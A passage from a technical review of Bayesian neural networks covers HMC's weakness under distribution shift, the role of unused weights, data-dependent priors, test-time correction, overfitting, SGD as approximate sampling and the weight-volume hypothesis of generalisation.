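| Deep ensemble | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.3% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| Cyclical sampler | 83.5% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 74.4% | 69.4% |
| Learned sampler | 84.6% | 80.6% | 76.9% | 71.4% | 63.9% |
| HMC | 82.1% | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.7% | 57.3% |

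HMC's accuracy is nearly three points below the ensemble's at the mildest corruption level and 14 points below at the strongest. The learned sampler, which matched HMC most closely on clean images, also loses accuracy quickly as corruption grows. This suggests that the weakness comes from the posterior rather than from a fault in one HMC run.

The problem also appears in smaller networks. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, ran one HMC chain of 100 iterations on each. On MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, a sampled convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When the digit classifiers were tested on house numbers, the sampled convolutional networks were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than even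 a single trained network. HMC was competitive on clean digits and on digits that had been shifted, rotated or scaled.

A milder version of this effect appears in regression. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* describes an experiment that started from a trained network and sampled a growing share of its weights with HMC, largest weights first. On random test splits, the scores improved and then levelled off as more weights were sampled. A second set of splits sorted the data by one input and held out the middle tenth, so the network had to predict across a gap. On these splits, the scores improved at first and then got worse.

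### Why unused weights do harm

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trace the failure to weights that had no effect during training. In MNIST, the pixels near the border have intensity zero in every image. A first-layer weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore draws this weight at random from its prior. Gradient descent with weight decay shrinks the same weight to zero, because only the penalty acts on it.

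The random weights affect a prediction only when the test image has brightness at the border. Suppose 100 border pixels rise from 0 to 0.5 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.2. The sum entering a hidden unit then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.2\times\sqrt{100\times0.5^2}=1$. A shift of 1 moves a tanh unit from 0 to 0.76. The same pixels cause no shift in a network trained with weight decay, because the decay drives these weights to zero.

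In a model that is linear in its weights, the random shifts cancel in the model average, so the average prediction equals that of the most probable weights. Nonlinear units prevent this cancellation. For example, if a ReLU unit normally receives an input of 0, a random shift with a standard deviation of 1 gives it an average output of 0.4, because the unit cuts off the negative shifts and keeps the positive ones.

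Pixels don't have to be black for this to happen. Any fixed linear relation between the inputs leaves some combination of weights undetermined. If two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training image, write their contribution to a hidden unit as

$$u_1x_1+u_2x_2=\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

The last term is zero throughout training, so the difference $u_1-u_2$ keeps its prior spread. When noise makes the two pixels differ, the term is no longer zero and $u_1-u_2$ affects the output. The same argument applies in a convolutional layer to the small patches that each filter covers, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

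Tests on MNIST support this explanation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly in directions where the training images hardly varied, while the trained weights were close to zero there. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation badly hurt the model average but not the trained network. Noise along the 50 directions of most variation affected both about equally.

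Deep ensembles avoid this weakness because weight decay shrinks each member's unused weights toward zero. Without weight decay, those weights would stay at their random initial values, and the ensemble could have the same weakness.

The mechanism does not easily explain why Langevin sampling did well. With the 2021 study's step size of 0.000001 and prior variance of 1/5, a Langevin chain spreads over the prior in an unconstrained direction in fewer than 1,000 epochs, and the study's chains ran for 10,000. Their unused weights should therefore have been about as random as HMC's, yet Langevin sampling's accuracy on corrupted images was eight points higher.

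The 2021 HMC study offered a related explanation. HMC samples have a higher training loss than the trained network, so each is a worse classifier on its own. Averaging their predictions makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. On MNIST with strong noise, a single HMC sample was around 20% accurate, compared with nearly 60% for the trained network. Sampling at a temperature of 0.001 closed the gap. Cooling also shrinks the unused weights, so this result fits both explanations. But in the follow-up experiments, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt performance under brightness changes, and brought little improvement overall.

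### A prior that follows the data

Since the unused weights keep their prior, one repair is to give them a narrower one. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov for each unit's first-layer weights:

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\varepsilon$. Take two neighbouring pixels that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their scaled sum $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ has a variance of 1.95 and their scaled difference has a variance of 0.05. The prior therefore allows 39 times as much variance for weights that respond to the sum as for weights that respond to the difference. The covariance uses the training inputs but not their labels, so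 the prior does not count the evidence in the labels twice.

With this prior, HMC improved on most corruptions and became competitive with deep ensembles, especially on noise and on photographs from another collection. It still did worse than a single trained network on images with altered contrast. The prior also helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a second prior restricting the sum of each filter's weights. EmpCov changes the prior only for the first layer, but the training data also leave the outgoing weights of a deeper unit undetermined if that unit is always off in training. The experiments covered only small networks because HMC takes so much compute.

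The poor predictions under distribution shift also puzzled Neal and were one reason he wanted to repeat the experiments with prior scales that the sampler infers. The 2021 study had tried several fixed scales on MNIST without closing the gap at a temperature of 1. Inferred scales might do better, but the mechanism suggests they would help mainly when the useful weights are themselves small or when the prior for the scales favours small values. If all first-layer weights share one scale, the weights on informative pixels determine it, and the unused weights spread just as widely. If every pixel has its own scale, the labels contain no information about the scale of a pixel that is always black, so the result depends on the prior for that scale.

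### Corrections at prediction time

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, left the prior alone and changed how the network makes predictions. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted test images and transforms the features at each layer so that their means and covariances match those from the training images. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2 in the corrupted batch, a value of 2.5 becomes $(2.5-0.5)/2=1$. For images, the method matches spatial correlations separately in each channel, so it can undo simple blurring.

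ShiftMatch leaves the training images unchanged, so the posterior stays the same and Wang and Aitchison could reuse the 2021 HMC samples. At the strongest corruption, it improved HMC's accuracy by 24.6%, enough for HMC to beat a plain deep ensemble overall. But it also improved the ensemble's accuracy by 12.4%, and the plain ensemble did not have access to the batch of corrupted images. ShiftMatch cannot correct an image by itself, and it works best when the images in a batch share the same corruption.

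*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a prior that depends on the test input as well as the training inputs, written $p(w\mid x_{1:n},x^*)$. It is meant to raise uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. Unlike with an ordinary prior, the posterior over the weights changes with each unlabelled test input, so running HMC again for each one would take far too much compute.

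EmpCov makes the network nearly ignore an unfamiliar input direction, which suits camera noise, while the 2025 prior makes the prediction less certain, which is safer if the unfamiliar input could change the correct answer. For example, a medical measurement that was nearly constant among the training patients may matter a great deal for a patient with a different value.

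## Whether sampling prevents overfitting

A large network can overfit and do badly on test examples even when they come from the same source as its training examples. It learns accidental features of its training labels along with the real pattern, so its loss on new examples rises while its training loss keeps falling.

Suppose similar, blurry photographs are labelled "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. The best prediction for a new photograph from this group gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, and its average log loss is 0.50. A network that memorises every training label with a probability of 0.99 has a training loss of 0.01. If it then gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph, again with a probability of 0.99, it is right 68% of the time and its test loss is 1.48.

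### How gradient training limits overfitting

Neal recalls that around 1990 people kept their networks small, added weight decay and stopped training early, sometimes only because their computers were too slow to train until the network overfitted. Today's networks are much larger, and people limit overfitting with more data, minibatches, dropout, early stopping and ensembles. Dropout switches off random units at every training step, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. Data augmentation makes the accidental details of any one image harder to memorise.

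Most methods for preventing overfitting have a setting, such as the strength of the weight decay or when to stop training. People choose it by comparing scores on a validation set, which leaves fewer examples for training. After many comparisons, the best-scoring setting may have done well partly by chance.

### The argument for the model average

The Bayesian argument starts from an assumption about where the data come from:

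1. Suppose the true weights are a random draw from the prior, and the training labels come from the likelihood at those weights.
2. Given the training labels, the true weights then follow the posterior.
3. The label of a new example therefore follows the probabilities $p_k$ that the model average gives.
4. Anyone who predicts other probabilities $q_k$ has an expected log loss of

$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k+\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

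The last sum is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so no other method that uses the same data can have a lower expected loss, even with careful tuning.

The two weight settings from the teacher test, A and B, are equally probable before any data and give the label 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. After one training example with the label 1, A is the more probable setting, so training would pick it and predict a 90% chance that the next label is 1. The model average predicts 75%, which is the correct figure. Training has therefore overfitted the one example, and its expected loss is 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the average.

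The argument holds for any number of weights and any amount of data. Early stopping also has no purpose, because once the chain has converged, more samples only reduce the random error of the average.

The claim about larger networks needs more care because a larger network is a different model with a different prior, and the two priors cannot both be exactly right. With Neal's scaling of the output weights, the prior over functions barely changes as a layer gets wider, so extra units should do little harm.

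### Close fits that average out

Networks sampled from the posterior can each fit the training labels closely without their average prediction overfitting. Suppose ten sampled networks have all memorised the cat and dog labels of the training photographs, each with a training loss of 0.01, but differ on new photographs. For one new photograph, eight give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01, so the average is 0.794. If 80% of such photographs show cats, the average prediction has an expected loss of 0.50, which is practically the best possible, while a network picked at random from the ten has an expected loss of 1.48.

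Averaging the predictions of sampled networks prevents overfitting only if the networks disagree in the right proportions. If ten networks all copied the label of the same training photograph, their average would be as bad as any one of them. The training labels don't determine how the networks behave between training examples, so that behavior depends on the prior.

### Where the argument fails

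The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. In the example with A and B, if someone gives A a prior probability of 99% when the two are equally common, the model average predicts 90% after one label of 1. Its expected loss is then 0.65, no better than using A alone.

A wrong likelihood can also cause overfitting. Suppose the true value at one input of a regression has a prior variance of 1, and there is one noisy label for it. With an assumed noise variance of 0.01, the posterior mean is 99% of the label, so the prediction copies nearly all of the noise. If the real noise variance is 1, the best prediction is only 50% of the label. A wrong likelihood can instead cause underfitting, as it did when Marek and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20 with data augmentation at a temperature of 1.

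The guarantee also applies only to samples from the posterior. If a chain starts at an overfitted network and stays near it, its samples will be overfitted too, and until a chain converges, running it longer can make its predictions worse. Held-out data are therefore still useful for checking a sampler.

### Neal's run on the Bioresponse data

Overfitting was a real danger in Neal's 10-hour HMC run on Kaggle's Bioresponse molecule data, because his network had nearly six weights for every training case. He kept 751 cases for validation. The network fed each of the six groups of features into its own layer of eight units, then combined the results in two more hidden layers.

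Over the run's 4,000 iterations, Neal measured error as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. A network that always answers 50% has an error of 0.25. The scale on his plot of training and validation error for the whole run goes from 0.05 to 0.25, while the scale on his plot of predictive performance goes from 0.16 to 0.24. The sampled networks evidently fitted the training cases much more closely than the validation cases.

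Neal then compared the predictions of single iterations with averages over 5, 25, 250 and 1,000 iterations. Averaging must help, for the same reason that it helps with log loss. If two iterations give a case with the label 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The averaged prediction of 0.6 has an error of 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the two predictions. The distance between the curves therefore measures how much the sampled networks disagree, and it would exist even if the chain had not reached the posterior.

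The run is weak evidence about overfitting because Neal gave no score for a network trained by gradient descent on the same data. A classification score also has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, given 751 validation cases and an error rate near 25%.

In *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, Heek and Kalchbrenner compare a minibatch sampler with gradient descent at a larger scale, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report that the sampler was "intrinsically robust to overfitting". HMC's six-point lead over a single trained network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation also suggests that sampling resists overfitting, though most of that lead came from averaging, which a deep ensemble also does.

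### Gradient descent as an approximate sampler

Minibatch training is noisy, so gradient descent may already act partly as a sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) analyses training with a constant learning rate. Near a minimum, the gradient pulls the weights back toward it while minibatch noise perturbs them, and the weights settle into a stationary distribution.

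Take one weight, and let $a$ be the curvature of the average loss, $c$ the variance of the gradient between examples, $B$ the minibatch size, $n$ the number of examples and $\eta$ the learning rate on the average loss. For small steps,

$$\text{variance under training}=\frac{\eta c}{2aB},\qquad \text{posterior variance}=\frac{1}{na}.$$

The two are equal when $\eta=2B/(nc)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the temperature at which training samples, $T=\eta nc/(2B)$. Momentum $\mu$ multiplies this temperature by $1/(1-\mu)$.

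In the earlier example of stochastic-gradient HMC, minibatch noise raised the temperature from 1 to 1.025. Ordinary training with the same settings has no injected noise, so its temperature is only 0.025, and it samples a very cold posterior. Within a run, weights with noisier gradients have higher temperatures, so no single learning rate suits every weight. Mandt and colleagues proved that rescaling the steps by the inverse of the full noise covariance would correct this, but that matrix is far too large for a deep network.

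Their analysis assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, the steps are small, and the loss is quadratic around the minimum. They tested it on linear and logistic regression, where the samples came close to the true posterior. They concede that the assumptions often fail early in training, while the weights are still moving towards a minimum. Since the analysis covers a single bowl-shaped region, it does not predict which region training will reach. Most training runs also shrink the learning rate towards zero, which removes the noise.

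Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue for a weaker correspondence that does not require the loss surface to be a simple bowl. They find that late in training the weights follow a tempered posterior, restricted to the regions the optimiser can reach.

Without noise, gradient descent no longer corresponds to sampling from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior, and illustrate the problem with a quadratic loss. If the starting weights have a variance of 1, the variance in a direction with curvature $h$ after training for a time $t$ is $e^{-2ht}$. At $t=2$, the variance in a direction with curvature 1 is about 160,000 times the variance in a direction with curvature 4. Under the posterior with a flat prior,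 it is 4 times as large.

Sampling with very little noise can also give different results from training with no noise. If a ridge separates two valleys in the loss, noiseless training stays in the valley where it started. A chain with any noise, however small, eventually visits both and spends time in each in proportion to its probability. The final state of noiseless training therefore need not be the low-noise limit of the posterior, and the calculations in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) depend on this distinction.

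### Which functions training finds

A trained network could compute the same kind of function as a posterior sample even if its weights follow a different distribution. An early test, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found that two variants of stochastic gradient descent reached particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data would.

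Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 training images, stopped as soon as the network classified all of them correctly, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They repeated the training a million times from different random initializations, and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 answers matched.

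Of about $10^{30}$ possible functions, each a string of answers, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the training runs and 90% of the posterior draws. Functions found by both methods made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for the training runs and 1.61% for the posterior draws.

These results are strong evidence that training and sampling favour the same functions on this task, but Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network. Two-class labels on a hundred test images also describe a function only coarsely.

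With 20% of the training labels randomised, the two methods no longer agreed closely. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average test error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the posterior draws. This is the clearest case here of Bayesian inference overfitting less than gradient descent. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since training continued until the network had learned the wrong labels too, whereas the Gaussian process allows for label noise.

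### Simple functions and weight volume

One explanation for such agreement is that simple functions take up more of weight space. A function that requires ten weights to be right to within a thousandth of their range, and leaves the rest free, occupies about $10^{-30}$ of the space, while one that requires twenty occupies about $10^{-60}$. Almost any method of finding weights that fit the data would then arrive at the simpler function.

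Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, makes this idea precise. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of the weights around a minimum whose loss is within $c$ of the lowest value. As $c$ shrinks,

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For two weights with the loss $u^2+v^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi c$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is only $u^2$, and $v$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the region is a strip of area $2\sqrt c$, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. At $c=0.0001$ the strip is 64 times as large as the disc. A smaller $\lambda$ means more room, and the advantage grows as more data force $c$ down.

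Posterior sampling automatically favours wider minima. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that the chance of sampling from a minimum is proportional to the total posterior probability of the bowl around it. If one minimum has a summed loss 10 lower than another, its posterior density is about 22,000 times higher. But if the other is twice as wide in 15 directions, its volume is 32,768 times larger, so the sampler visits it more often. The same paper uses this to explain why a single posterior sample often has a lower test error than the weights with the lowest loss.

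In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Bushnaq objects to the 2021 HMC study because he thinks the architecture, not the optimiser, makes networks generalise.

Several measurements support the volume account. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region of weight settings around a trained network in which its predictions stay nearly the same. They compared an ordinary image classifier with 3.4 million weights to one deliberately trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the bad one had the smaller volume. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found that the most common weight settings at a given training loss generalised as well as or better than those from gradient descent. The advantage was smaller in wider networks.

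### Evidence that gradient descent adds something

The most direct test is to draw weights from the prior at random until a network fits every training label. Researchers call this "guess and check", and each success is an exact posterior sample if the likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used it on 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. The networks found this way averaged 82.8% test accuracy, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent.

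Chiang and colleagues had earlier found the two methods equal. Peleg and Hein attributed this to large starting weights, which make the loss tiny as soon as the network fits the data, so training practically stops. With those starting weights, their gradient-trained networks also reached only 83.6%.

This comparison is unfair to sampling because it uses single random networks rather than a model average. But if the prior were right, a single draw in a two-class problem would on average make at most twice as many errors as the model average. Since the random networks had an error of 17.2%, the model average would have an error of at least 8.6%, and no method could be expected to do better than that average. Gradient descent had an error of 3.7%. This is only one small task, but the result suggests that the function that labels handwritten digits does not resemble functions drawn from this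 prior.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that sampling can fail in this way. They studied how well a product of several weight matrices recovers a simple matrix from a few measurements. As the weight matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent is known to generalise well. Roughly, under the usual priors the entries of a very wide product are almost independent, so measuring some of them gives almost no information about the others. Widening the network therefore hurts Bayesian sampling here because it makes the prior worse. But with a suitably normalised Gaussian prior and no activation function, guess and check approached perfect recovery as the number of layers grew.

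The amount of data also matters. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the unfavourable experiments had used at most 32 training images and the favourable ones many more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, using networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. Drawing such networks at random until one fits hundreds of images would take far too long, so they used a Metropolis-style random walk that flips a few weights at a time. A penalty pushes the walk away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, and the size of the penalty needed at each combination shows how many networks have that combination.

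The table gives test accuracy for their smallest network, which had about 76,000 weights. The random networks fit every training image.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | FashionMNIST, random | FashionMNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on FashionMNIST. The trend held in most of the other comparisons, except for a deeper network on MNIST between 300 and 600 images. Even at 600 images, gradient descent was still clearly ahead of a typical random network. Whether the gap would close with 50,000 images and ordinary weights is unknown. The table again compares single networks, which leaves out the benefit of averaging.

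Networks with the same test accuracy can also differ in how well they withstand later training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports such a case on modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). Networks sampled at equilibrium and networks trained by AdamW, a standard optimiser with weight decay, both memorised new, noisy data. Afterwards, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The sampled networks spread their computation over more independent directions in their weight matrices, which may have protected what they had learned. The task is artificial, so the result is only a hint of what would happen with photographs or text.
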